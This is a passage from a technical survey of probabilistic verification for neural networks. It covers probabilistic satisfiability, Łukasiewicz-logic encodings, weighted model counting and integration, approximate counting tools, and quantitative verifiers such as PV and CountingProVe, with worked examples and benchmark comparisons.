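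Column generation also carries over. In step 4, the new assignment must satisfy the theory as well as the hard clauses, so the search becomes a MaxSMT problem. Suppose we add P(y ≥ 0.5) = 0.4 to the two probabilities for x. The search may then have to maximise the number of true statements among x ≥ 0.5, x ≤ −0.5 and y < 0.5. A purely Boolean solver would make all three true, but a MaxSMT solver finds that no input makes more than one of them true. Their probabilities can therefore add up to at most 1. The stated probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1, so the instance is unsatisfiable.

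The problem also stays in NP for ReLU networks with linear conditions on their inputs and outputs. The certificate lists at most k + 1 truth assignments, each with the neuron phases that let linear programming find an input for it, as for an ordinary query. A satisfying distribution can put all its probability on these inputs, so a sat answer means only that some distribution fits, possibly a very artificial one.

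For verification, the useful result is therefore the upper end of the interval, which is the largest probability of a violation that the stated facts allow. The small network satisfies y < 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. If an engineer knows only that inputs fall in this range 95% of the time, the probability that y reaches 1.5 is at most 0.05.

An engineer can combine several such results. Suppose a verifier has proved a property of a network on two overlapping regions, and inputs fall in the first with probability 0.7 and in the second with probability 0.6. Any violation must lie outside both regions, so its probability is at most 0.3. Assuming that the two events are independent would lower this limit to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which could be much too low because the second region might lie entirely inside the first.

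The method is computationally demanding because each round of column generation involves an optimisation over the network that is at least as hard as a verification query, and there may be many rounds. It is attractive when someone knows only a few probabilities. If the full distribution of the inputs is known, the probability of a violation is a single number, and computing it is a different problem.

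### Networks in Łukasiewicz logic

PSAT has hardly been applied to neural networks. In 2011, Finger and De Bona listed hardware and software verification among its potential uses, but remarked that there were few if any practical algorithms. The closest work on networks comes from Finger and Sandro Preto, who use a different extension of Boolean logic.

In Łukasiewicz logic, a formula can have any truth value from 0 to 1. The connectives are arithmetic operations on these values:

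| Formula | Truth value |
|---|---|
| ¬p | 1 − p |
| p ⊕ q (a form of "or") | min(1, p + q) |
| p ⇒ q | min(1, 1 − p + q) |
| p ⇔ q | 1 − \|p − q\| |

An implication p ⇒ q is fully true exactly when p ≤ q, so formulas can express inequalities. Every formula computes a continuous piecewise linear function of its variables, and so does a ReLU network.

The small network has a very short formula. Inputs to a formula must lie between 0 and 1, so let u = (x + 1)/2 for x in [−1, 1]. The formula u ⇔ ¬u has the value 1 − |2u − 1|, and its negation

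¬(u ⇔ ¬u)

has the value |2u − 1| = |x|, which is the network's output.

Preto and Finger show how to state two kinds of property in this language in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*. Reachability, whether the output can reach a given value, becomes satisfiability. To check whether the small network can output at least 0.5, one adds a variable z with the condition z ⇔ ¬z, which forces z to be 0.5, and the formula z ⇒ ¬(u ⇔ ¬u). Both are fully true at u = 1, so the network can output at least 0.5. Robustness becomes entailment, where one formula is fully true whenever certain others are. This robustness is global, so it requires two copies of the network's formula. On the small network, an output of at least 0.75 guarantees an output of at least 0.5 after any change in u of up to 0.125.

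Deciding satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete, as it is for Boolean formulas. Until recently, the obstacle was translating networks into the logic. Preto and Finger's earlier method listed every linear piece of the network's function, and the number of pieces it had to consider grew exponentially with the number of neurons. They still used the approach on a trained network in a case study for *Proving properties of binary classification neural networks via Łukasiewicz logic* (2023).

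*A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) removed this obstacle in November with a method that translates one neuron at a time. A hidden neuron's output may exceed 1, so the method divides it by its largest possible value M and multiplies the next layer's weights by M to compensate. Preto and Finger also tested an alternative that replaces such a neuron with ⌊M⌋ + 1 smaller ones whose outputs add up to the original, which takes 1,001 neurons if M is 1,000. The new method keeps the number of neurons the same, and the length of its formulas is polynomial in the size of the network.

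For random networks with 500 hidden neurons in ten layers, the program built the formulas in less than 5 seconds on average. This time covers only the translation, and the experiments did not verify any property. The method is exact, but the program computes the scaled weights in floating point and approximates them by fractions of limited size, so its formulas may differ slightly from the network.

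The truth values in this approach are not probabilities. A value of 0.5 for ¬(u ⇔ ¬u) means that the network outputs 0.5 on one input, and neither of the 2026 papers puts a distribution on the inputs. Finger's survey describes a probabilistic version of Łukasiewicz logic that can use the same kind of column generation as PSAT. Combining that logic with the new translation would make it possible to assign probabilities directly to statements about a network.

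## Weighted model counting and weighted model integration

The probability of a formula under a fully known distribution is the total probability of its satisfying assignments. A program that computes this total has to account for all of them, whereas a satisfiability solver can stop at the first one it finds.

### Weighted model counting

Logicians call a satisfying assignment a model. Model counting, also known as #SAT, asks how many models a Boolean formula has. Weighted model counting (WMC) gives each literal a non-negative weight, multiplies the weights of the literals in each model, and adds up the products:

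WMC(F, w) = Σ_M Π_ℓ w(ℓ)

Here M ranges over the models of F, and ℓ over the literals that are true in M.

Spallitta and Vardi use the formula F = (A₁ ∨ A₂) ∧ A₃ as an example. The three atoms have weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 when true, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 when false. Three of the eight truth assignments satisfy F:

| A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06 |
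| false | true | true | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16 |
| true | true | true | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24 |

The model count is 3 and the weighted count is 0.46. The two weights of each atom add up to 1, so 0.46 is the probability of F when the atoms are independent. A MaxSAT solver would return only the last row, which has about half of the total weight.

A conditional probability is the ratio of two weighted counts. The models of F in which A₁ is true have a total weight of 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30, so the probability of A₁ given F is 0.30/0.46, or about 0.65.

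The atoms do not have to be independent. Belle, Passerini and Van den Broeck (2015), in *Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains by Weighted Model Integration*, give an example with three atoms, p, q and r, where p and q cannot both be true. An assignment's weight is multiplied by 0.1 if p is true, by 1.2 if p ∨ r is true, and by 2.5 if q ⇒ r is true. The logarithms of these factors are Markov logic weights. As in the normal form for PSAT, a new atom can stand for each compound formula and carry its factor as a weight. The weights of the six permitted assignments add up to 10.1, and the weights of those with q true add up to 4, so P(q) is 4/10.1, or about 0.40.

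Model counting is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many certificates exist instead of whether one exists. A model count also determines satisfiability, since a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its count is zero. Counting can be hard even when satisfiability is easy to decide, as with formulas with two literals per clause, for which counting is still #P-complete.

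The two main methods in exact solvers are exhaustive DPLL search and knowledge compilation. The search stores the counts of subproblems and reuses them when the subproblems recur. Knowledge compilation translates the formula into a circuit on which a weighted count takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Compilation can be slow, but the circuit can be reused for queries with different weights. Compilation fails when no compact circuit exists and the program runs out of memory. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) describes WMC as a dominant framework for probabilistic reasoning and shows that it can also compute the probability of reaching a given state in a Markov chain without cycles.

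### Adding real variables

WMC handles only discrete distributions. In 2015, Belle and colleagues introduced weighted model integration (WMI), which extends WMC to SMT formulas that mix Boolean and real variables. Around the same time, Dmitry Chistikov and colleagues independently defined a related problem without weights.

The idea is to keep the sum over truth assignments but replace each assignment's weight with an integral. A truth assignment μ makes some linear inequalities true and others false, so the real values that agree with it form a convex region bounded by flat faces, called a polytope. The weight is now a function w of the real and Boolean variables. In the notation of Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, slightly simplified, the weighted model integral of a formula Δ is

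WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_μ w_μ(x) dx

The sum covers every truth assignment μ that satisfies Δ and is consistent with linear arithmetic, and w_μ is the weight function with the truth values from μ filled in. For (x < 0) ∨ (x > 1), three assignments satisfy the Boolean abstraction, but the sum excludes the one that makes both atoms true because no x satisfies both. If a formula has no real variables, WMI reduces to WMC.

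The probability of Γ given Δ is again a ratio:

P(Γ | Δ) = WMI(Γ ∧ Δ, w) / WMI(Δ, w)

Both Γ and Δ can be any formulas in linear real arithmetic, so the method can answer questions about complicated, disconnected regions.

Morettin and colleagues work through an example in which x and y lie between 0 and 1, and the atom A implies x + y ≤ 1. The weight is a product of two factors. The first is x if x + y ≤ 1, and 1 otherwise. The second is 1 if A is true, and y otherwise. Three truth assignments are possible:

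| A | x + y ≤ 1 | Weight | Region | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | x | Lower triangle | 1/6 |
| false | true | xy | Lower triangle | 1/24 |
| false | false | y | Upper triangle | 1/3 |

The formula rules out the fourth combination. In the first row, for example, x runs from 0 to 1 − y for each y, so the inner integral is (1 − y)²/2, and integrating this over y from 0 to 1 gives 1/6. The total is 4/24 + 1/24 + 8/24 = 13/24, so

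P(A) = (1/6) / (13/24) = 4/13, or about 0.31.

With a constant weight, the three regions would count equally and P(A) would be 1/3. The same integrals also give conditional probabilities. If we learn that x + y ≤ 1, only the first two rows remain, and the probability of A rises to (1/6)/(5/24) = 4/5. The line x + y = 1 has no area, so it doesn't matter whether the inequality is strict.

Weights do not have to add up to 1, but their relative sizes matter. In an example from Belle and colleagues, x lies between 0 and 10, with a uniform weight of 0.1 when p is true and a triangular weight of 2x when p is false. These weights integrate to 1 and 100, so p has a probability of 1/101. Dividing the second weight by 100 would make the two cases equally likely.

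### Two separate costs

WMI is difficult partly because each additional atom can double the number of regions. It is also at least as hard as counting models, since it includes WMC as a special case.

Integrating over a single region can also be hard, even when the weight is constant. *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (Shaw, Sarkar and Meel, 2025) cites a 1988 result that computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard. Part of the reason is that a short list of inequalities can describe a complicated shape. For example, a cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces but more than a million corners.

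The difficulty of integration depends most on the number of dimensions. If that number is fixed, integrating a polynomial over a polytope takes polynomial time, even when the polynomial has a high degree. High degrees arise easily, because multiplying the weights of n literals, each a polynomial of degree k, gives a polynomial of degree up to nk.

Polynomials are popular weight functions because their sums, products and integrals are also polynomials, and because piecewise polynomials can approximate any density. The approximation can be poor where the density is low. Belle and colleagues approximate a standard normal distribution between −3 and 3 with five constant pieces. Under their approximation, the probability of a value above 1.5 is 6.5%, close to the correct 6.6%, but the probability of a value above 2.5 is about 2.2%, more than four times the correct 0.5%. An "exact" integral is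 exact only for the approximate density, which is a serious limitation when the event of interest is rare. Pieces of higher degree fit better, and they may take less computation than many more simple pieces.

In *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025) speed up the integration with a graphics processor. Their program, GASP!, cuts each polytope into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, then evaluates the polynomial at selected points of each simplex and adds up the results with fixed weights. This gives the exact integral of the polynomial, and the simplices can be processed in parallel. GASP! relies on another solver to divide up the formula and does not reduce the number of polytopes.

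### Enumerating fewer regions

WMI-PA, an earlier solver by Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, uses an SMT solver to list the truth assignments. This avoids assignments that contradict arithmetic, but WMI-PA still assigns a value to every condition in the weight function, including conditions that make no difference. *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (Spallitta, Masina and colleagues, 2023) shows how much work this can waste.

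In their example, x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 3. The weight function consists of nested if-then-else conditions on the atoms A₁, A₂, x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 2. These five atoms have 24 consistent truth assignments, so WMI-PA computes 24 integrals. Six are enough:

| Values that matter | Weight | Integral | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁²x₂ | 9.33 | 2 |
| A₁, x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ < 1 | x₁³x₂ | 1.88 | 2 |
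| A₁, x₁ < 1, x₂ ≥ 2 | x₁x₂² | 3.17 | 2 |
| A₁, x₁ < 1, x₂ < 2 | x₁x₂³ | 2 | 2 |
| ¬A₁, A₂ | 2x₁x₂ | 18 | 1 |
| ¬A₁, ¬A₂ | 3x₁x₂ | 27 | 1 |

Each row is a partial assignment, which leaves some atoms open. The first four rows leave A₂ open. Both of its values would give the same integral, so the solver computes the integral once and doubles it. In general, k open Boolean atoms give a multiplier of 2ᵏ. An open inequality needs no multiplier, because leaving it open merges two neighbouring regions into one. The total is 77.75, and P(A₁) is 32.75/77.75, or about 0.42. Without the multipliers, P(A₁) would be 0.27.

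The solver has to know which atoms it can leave open. Spallitta and colleagues add clauses that are always true, such as

¬A₁ ∨ (x₁ ≥ 1) ∨ ¬(x₁ ≥ 1).

This clause is logically redundant, but the enumerator must assign values to enough atoms to make every clause true. If A₁ is false, the clause is already true and x₁ ≥ 1 can stay unassigned. If A₁ is true, the enumerator must assign x₁ ≥ 1 a value, which is required to compute the weight function. An SMT solver normally deletes such clauses before it starts, so the researchers had to modify their solver, MathSAT, to keep them.

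This set of clauses, called the conditional skeleton, grows in proportion to the size of the weight function. But the decision diagrams that knowledge compilation uses for WMI can grow exponentially, and may need 2ᴺ branches for a product of N if-then-else factors.

The first solver to exploit the structure in this way was SA-WMI-PA, from *SMT-based Weighted Model Integration with Structure Awareness* (2022). Its successor, SAE4WMI, builds the skeleton explicitly and also leaves more Boolean atoms open. The number of integrals in three small examples shows the effect of each step:

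| Example | WMI-PA | SA-WMI-PA | SAE4WMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested conditions, as above | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions that contain "and" and "or" | 20 | 11 | 8 |
| Constant weight, three Boolean atoms | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In the second example, the weight function has only four different pieces, but none of them is convex. The smallest number of convex regions that covers them is eight.

On random problems with three Boolean and three real variables, both structure-aware solvers were much faster than WMI-PA and computed far fewer integrals. The difference between the two was small on these problems but much larger on density estimation trees, which are decision trees with a probability at each leaf, because the trees have many Boolean atoms. The queries were for the probability of an inequality between several variables. Knowledge compilation had done well on inequalities with at most half of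 the continuous variables, but SAE4WMI was competitive even on these, and the enumeration methods did better on inequalities with more variables. Kurscheidt and colleagues chose SAE4WMI to divide up formulas for GASP!, calling it the most advanced solver for arbitrary non-convex constraints.

With fewer regions to process, integration often becomes the bottleneck. Spallitta and colleagues therefore also tried Monte Carlo integration, which estimates a region's volume and multiplies it by the average weight at randomly chosen points. This was much faster than exact integration. Using more points improved accuracy and took little extra time, because enumerating regions and estimating volumes took most of the time. The enumeration stays exact, so an assignment that violates a hard constraint never contributes to the result. But the library they used, VolEsti, gives no guarantee about the size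 of the error.

### Counting one cell

Hashing provides such a guarantee for discrete problems. The method divides the solutions at random into cells of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one cell, and multiplies by the number of cells.

A simple way to make cells is to pick a random subset of the bits in a solution and require their sum to be even or odd, also chosen at random. On average, half of the solutions meet this parity constraint. Suppose a formula has 5,000 solutions. Six parity constraints leave about 78, and seven leave about 39. If the solver finds 41 solutions in the chosen cell with seven constraints, the estimate is 41 × 2⁷ = 5,248.

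A cell could by chance contain far too many or too few solutions, but the parity constraints make this unlikely because any two solutions fall into the cell independently of each other. This independence limits the standard deviation of the cell size to the square root of its average, which is about 6 for an average of 39. Repeating the procedure with new constraints and taking the median of the estimates makes a large error even less likely.

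Belle, Van den Broeck and Passerini, in *Hashing-Based Approximate Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains*, took up the problem of extending this approach from Boolean formulas to formulas with real variables in 2015. Shaw and Meel (2025), in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, apply it to a wide range of SMT theories with a tool called pact. The input is a formula, a list of its bit-vector variables (whole numbers with a fixed number of bits), a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If the true count is c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate lies between

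c/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)c.

The number of SMT solver calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of listed variables. It also grows with 1/ε², so precise estimates require many more calls.

The tool pact counts the bit-vector values for which at least one choice of the other variables satisfies the formula. The other variables may be real numbers, but pact does not measure the volume of their solutions. In the example with A, x and y, both truth values of A have solutions, so the count would be 2 whatever the areas of the triangles. This count suits questions such as how many paths through a program can lead to an error, but it does not replace WMI.

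Shaw and Meel tested pact on 3,119 problems from the SMT-LIB collection, with a one-hour limit for each. Using parity constraints as hash functions, pact finished 456, compared with 83 for the earlier tool by Chistikov and colleagues. The problems were designed for a single satisfiability check, whereas counting requires many, which helps explain why pact left 85% unfinished. With two other hash functions, based on multiplication, it finished only 33 and 40 problems, even though these functions divide the solutions into more cells with each constraint. Multiplication is hard for SMT solvers, while the SAT solver inside pact has special support for parity constraints.

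### Volumes from overlapping polytopes

For a uniform distribution over a box, the probability of a formula is the volume of its solutions divided by the volume of the box. Shaw and colleagues' tool ttc estimates the volume of the solutions for formulas in linear real arithmetic. It uses random sampling instead of hashing and does not require non-overlapping regions.

Dividing a solution set into separate pieces can produce far more of them than its shape suggests. In one case, 7 overlapping polytopes became 20,595 disjoint ones. The tool therefore lets the polytopes overlap and corrects for the double counting as it goes:

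1. Estimate the volume of the next polytope.
2. Delete every stored sample point that lies inside it.
3. Add new random points from the polytope, in proportion to its volume. If there are too many points to store, halve the sampling rate and delete about half of the stored points.
4. After the last polytope, divide the number of stored points by the sampling rate.

Suppose two squares of area 400 overlap in an area of 100, and the tool samples at a rate of one point per 10 units of area. The first square contributes about 40 points. The tool deletes the 10 or so that lie inside the second square, then adds about 40 new points from the second square. About 70 points remain, which matches the union's area of 700.

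The algorithm guarantees that the estimate lies between (1 − ε) and (1 + ε) times the true volume with probability at least 1 − δ. ttc does not fully inherit this guarantee because it estimates the volumes of polytopes with faster methods that work well in practice. Known methods with proven accuracy need on the order of 10¹⁶·n³ steps for a polytope in n dimensions. The number of polytopes can also be exponential in the number of atoms.

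| | pact | ttc |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Number of bit-vector solutions | Volume of the solution set |
| Test problems | 3,119 from SMT-LIB | 1,131 synthetic |
| Finished within an hour | 456 | 1,112 |
| Best earlier tool | 83 | 145 |
| Typical error | 3% (average) | 5.9% (median) |
| Largest error | 26% | 39% |

Both tools ran with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so the observed errors are much smaller than the permitted ones. But measuring the error requires an exact answer, which was available for 64 of the pact problems and 142 of the ttc problems. Most of those 64 had fewer than 500 solutions. The ttc problems also suited the tool, because each was already a union of overlapping polytopes in 6 to 34 dimensions. Shaw and colleagues left out the SMT-LIB problems because the earlier tools treated the very thin regions in those problems as having no volume.

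A tolerance of 0.8 is too loose for conditional probabilities, which are calculated by dividing one estimate by another. If the numerator is 80% too high and the denominator 80% too low, the ratio is nine times too large. With ε = 0.1, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. The stricter setting had little effect on the performance of ttc, which still solved 1,110 problems, although its largest observed error exceeded 10%.

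## Computing the probability that a network violates a property

An ordinary verification query returns sat for a network that fails on half of its inputs and also for one that fails on a single input in a billion. A quantitative query distinguishes the two. It adds a probability distribution over the inputs and a threshold k, and the question becomes whether

P(output condition holds | input condition holds) ≥ k.

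In a small example, the network computes f(x) = |x|, x is uniform on [−1, 1], and an output of at least 0.5 is a violation. The violating inputs form two regions, −1 ≤ x ≤ −0.5 and 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1. Each has probability 1/4, so the network violates the property with probability 1/2. The answer to the quantitative query is yes for k = 0.4 and no for k = 0.9.

Setting k = 1 almost recovers the ordinary query, but the two differ when violations exist and have zero probability. For example, the property y < 1 fails only at x = −1 and x = 1. An ordinary solver returns sat, but the property holds with probability 1.

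For some properties, a yes/no answer is useless. Suppose the network labels an input "far" if f(x) ≥ 0.5 and "near" otherwise. Global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same label. This fails for every positive ε, because 0.5 and a slightly smaller number receive different labels. Morettin and colleagues point out that the same is true of any classifier whose inputs have a nonzero probability of falling close to the decision boundary, so the solver's answer is known in advance. The probability of a failure is more informative. For two independently drawn inputs, the labels differ about 5.1% of the time when the inputs are within 0.1 of each other and about 0.5% of the time when they are within 0.01.

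### A verifier based on weighted model integration

Morettin and colleagues compute the conditional probability in the query as a ratio of two weighted model integrals. For the small network, the weight is 1/2 everywhere on [−1, 1], and the integral has one term for each combination of phases:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inputs with y ≥ 0.5 | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1/4 |
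| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x ≤ −0.5 | 1/4 |
| active | active | none | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | none | 0 |

The user encodes the network, the distribution and the property separately. The method works on decision trees and random forests as well as ReLU networks, since a tree is already a set of nested conditions. The distribution can be a model learned from data, such as a density estimation tree.

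Some properties compare two inputs, as in the robustness example above. For these, the encoding contains two copies of the network with different variable names. It also multiplies the weight function by a renamed copy of itself, so the two inputs are drawn independently. This technique, called self-composition, also covers monotonicity (a larger input never lowers the output) and individual fairness (similar people receive the same decision). It doubles the number of dimensions to integrate over.

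To reduce the number of integrals, the verifier first propagates bounds on the inputs through the model and deletes every condition whose truth value cannot change within those bounds. For a ReLU, this is the usual test for a fixed phase. The same step also prunes branches of a random forest.

It then divides the problem into up to 16 disjoint parts by fixing the truth values of four conditions. It chooses these conditions by drawing samples and finding ones that hold in close to half of the relevant cases. It computes the probabilities of the parts one at a time and stops as soon as their sum exceeds k times the probability of the input condition. Suppose the verifier checks whether the small network's violation probability exceeds 0.2, and splits on the phase of neuron 1. The first part contributes 1/4, so the verifier can stop there. To show that the probability does not exceed 0.6, it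 has to compute both parts.

### An income classifier

Morettin and colleagues tested several properties on a deliberately simple task. A network with two hidden layers of 8 neurons uses a person's weekly hours, years of experience and hourly wage to predict whether they earn more than $35,000 a year. They generated two versions of the data and lowered women's wages in one. Each version had 10,000 examples for the network and another 10,000 for a density estimation tree that served as the population model. In both versions, the network reached an accuracy of 0.9 after about 300 passes through its training data.

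Throughout training, an exact WMI solver computed the following:

- monotonicity in each feature, with inputs drawn uniformly because the requirement should hold for any population;
- the probability that the prediction stays the same when people overstate their experience by a random amount of up to 15 years;
- demographic parity, the rate of positive predictions for women divided by the rate for men.

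The classifier trained on unbiased data violated monotonicity in hourly wage on about 20% of the input volume. (The paper's text names hourly wage, but its graph caption names hours per week.) It was also more sensitive to overstated experience than the classifier trained on biased data. Morettin and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to ignore hourly wage.

The classifier trained on biased data satisfied all the monotonicity requirements and was more robust to the noise. But its demographic parity fell sharply as its accuracy rose, even though sex was not among its inputs. The two classifiers were equally accurate, and checking only the properties that either one satisfied would have missed its faults. The probabilities are exact for the given population model, but they come from one training run on each dataset.

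### How far exact integration scales

The larger experiments used a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and a random forest of 20 trees. For each of 100 test points, the verifier checked whether the probability of a different label nearby exceeded 0.1. Bound propagation made a large difference to the average time in seconds:

| | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
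|---|---|---|---|
| Network, without bounds | 7.9 | 83.9 | 275.6 |
| Network, with bounds | 0.35 | 10.3 | 71.4 |
| Forest, without bounds | 0.88 | 31.8 | 229.9 |
| Forest, with bounds | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.35 |

At a radius of 0.2, the results for the network were:

| Probability of a different label | Points | One problem | Parts in random order | Parts ordered by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 100 s | 100 s | 102 s |
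| Below 0.1 | 16 | 1,618 s | 1,303 s | 1,392 s |
| Above 0.1 | 12 | 5,067 s | 3,651 s | 2,744 s |

An ordinary verifier would classify all of the last 28 points as non-robust, but the quantitative verifier finds that 16 of them rarely change label. As expected, stopping early helps most in the bottom row, because the sum passes the threshold only there. The times vary widely within each row, and on the random forest the sampling often took more time than it saved.

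A further experiment compared the network with a forest of only 8 trees, meant as a substitute that needs less computation. For 78 of the 100 test points, the two models always agreed within 0.1 of the point. For 12, the probability that they disagreed in that region was above 0.1. A verifier designed only for neural networks could not make this comparison.

A hard query can take over an hour, which is slow for a network with 96 neurons and three inputs. The verifier addresses the number of regions but not the time needed to integrate over each one, which rises steeply with the number of inputs. Morettin and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

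### Bounding the probability with boxes

Bounds on a probability are often enough to compare it with a threshold. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) divide the input space into boxes. Bound propagation can sometimes show that the output condition holds everywhere in a box or nowhere in it. The total probability of the boxes where the condition holds everywhere is a lower bound on the probability that it holds, and 1 minus the total probability of the boxes where it holds nowhere is an upper bound. Their program, PV, repeatedly splits the undecided boxes with the largest probability.

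For the small network and the condition y ≥ 0.5, the search runs as follows:

| Split at | Newly decided boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| ±0.5 | [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1]: always true | 0.5 | 1 |
| ±0.25 | [−0.25, 0] and [0, 0.25]: never true | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| ±0.375 | [−0.375, −0.25] and [0.25, 0.375]: never true | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Each further round halves the gap. The second round already establishes that the probability is at least 0.4.

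Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability if the decision boundary has zero probability and the search meets three conditions. The bounds on the network's output must tighten as a box shrinks, the search must eventually process every box with positive probability, and it must keep splitting boxes along every input dimension.

PV may never reach an answer even when its bounds converge. In the example, the upper bound approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, so PV would never confirm that the probability is at most 0.5. The completeness theorem therefore excludes cases where the true probability equals the threshold. PV's fastest rule for choosing which dimension to split does not meet the condition about dimensions, but a variant that regularly splits the longest edge does, and runs at a similar speed.

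The best ordinary verifiers split on neurons as well as inputs. PV splits only on inputs because this produces boxes, whose probability is easy to calculate for many distributions, including Bayesian networks. Fixing a neuron's phase cuts the input space along slanted planes, which makes the probability of each region harder to calculate. For a normal distribution with correlated inputs, PV adds a linear layer before the network to turn independent inputs into correlated ones.

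Ladner and colleagues score only proofs and counterexamples in the annual competition, so comparisons of quantitative tools come mostly from their developers. On a benchmark from FairSquare, an earlier fairness verifier, PV took a median of 4 seconds on the problems both tools solved, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare. PV also solved four problems FairSquare could not finish in 15 minutes. The networks in this benchmark have at most two hidden neurons.

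For 25 inputs to an ACAS Xu network, PV bounded the probability of each possible advice around the input in an average of 21 seconds. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes for the same kind of problem on better hardware, according to its developers, though the inputs were different.

PV's speed depends more on the number of inputs than on the size of the network. Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark from US census data with one to eight input variables. PV solved every case with up to seven variables in under 30 minutes, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. For a fixed set of four variables, PV took about as long on a network with a layer of 10,000 neurons as on one with a layer of 10. The larger networks were no more accurate, so their decision boundaries were probably no more complicated. The result may therefore not hold for tasks that need a large network.

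Boetius and colleagues describe the bounds as certain, unlike statistical estimates. That certainty assumes exact arithmetic, since PV does not yet account for rounding errors in the probabilities it adds up.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the splits differently. They sample inputs, keep mostly those whose outputs lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fit a regression tree to them. The leaves of the tree become the new boxes, which tends to produce large boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The samples only guide the splitting, and bound propagation must still prove each box safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues report that their method is up to 10 times as fast as basic branch and bound. It is designed for normally distributed inputs, which are unbounded, so it searches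 only a finite region that contains the input with a probability of, for example, 99.999%. With that setting, it cannot show that the probability of a violation is below one in 100,000.

### Counting violations

If inputs come from a finite grid and are all equally likely, the probability of a violation is the number of inputs that violate the property divided by the number of grid points. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call this fraction the violation rate. With a grid spacing of 0.01, the small network has 201 inputs in [−1, 1], and 102 of them give an output of at least 0.5, a violation rate of 50.7%. A coarse grid can be misleading. With a spacing of 0.5, the rate is four out of five, or 80%.

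The exact algorithm sends a verifier two ordinary queries for each box, one looking for a violating input and the other for a safe input. If the first query is unsat, the whole box is safe. If the second is unsat, the whole box violates the property. If both are sat, the algorithm splits the box in half. In the paper's example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points violate the property.

Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete by adapting the reduction from 3-SAT in the Reluplex paper. They restrict each input variable to 0 or 1, which avoids the faulty step in the original proof. Each satisfying assignment then corresponds to exactly one violating input.

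The exact algorithm took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, and did not finish within 24 hours on networks with five. Their approximate method, CountingProVe, avoids searching the whole space:

1. Sample some violating inputs and split the region at their median, so that each side contains roughly half the violations.
2. Keep one side at random and discard the other. Repeat until the region is small enough for an exact count.
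3. Double the number of violations found once for each split, then shrink the result slightly, by a factor of 2^β.
4. Repeat the procedure t times and keep the smallest estimate.

The result is a lower bound that may fail with a small probability. In the small network, a split at 0 leaves half of the violations on each side, so doubling either half gives the correct rate of 0.5. A poor split at 0.75 gives an estimate of 0.75 from the left side and 0.25 from the right. The proof relies on the average being 0.5 for any split. By Markov's inequality, an estimate exceeds its average by a factor of 2^β or more with probability at most 2^−β. All t estimates are this high with probability at most 2^−βt. A bad split can therefore loosen the bound, but it doesn't make the bound less reliable.

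The same procedure applied to safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, each bound is correct with probability at least 99.2%. The paper claims the same confidence for the whole interval, but its argument supports only 98.4% confidence that both bounds are correct.

On 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, the intervals were 2.8 percentage points wide on average and took about four hours each to compute. Running the network on about 13,000 random inputs takes far less time and gives an interval of that width with 99% confidence. The method also cannot be used to show that a property always holds. For five networks that satisfy property 3, the upper bounds on the probability of violation were between 2.3% and 2.9%, and with β = 0.02 they could not have been below about 1.4%.

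Later tools from the same group are faster. Boetius and colleagues compare them with PV on property 2, with all inputs in the region equally likely:

| Network | PV after 10 s | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate (ProVe_SLR) | Upper bound with 99.9% confidence (ε-ProVe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min | 3.61%, 65 s |
| 4,9 | 0–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min | 0.73%, 20 s |
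| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min | 4.52%, 57 s |

ProVe_SLR ran on more powerful hardware. In 13 of 36 cases, PV found a tighter upper bound than ε-ProVe in less time, and PV's bounds do not depend on chance.

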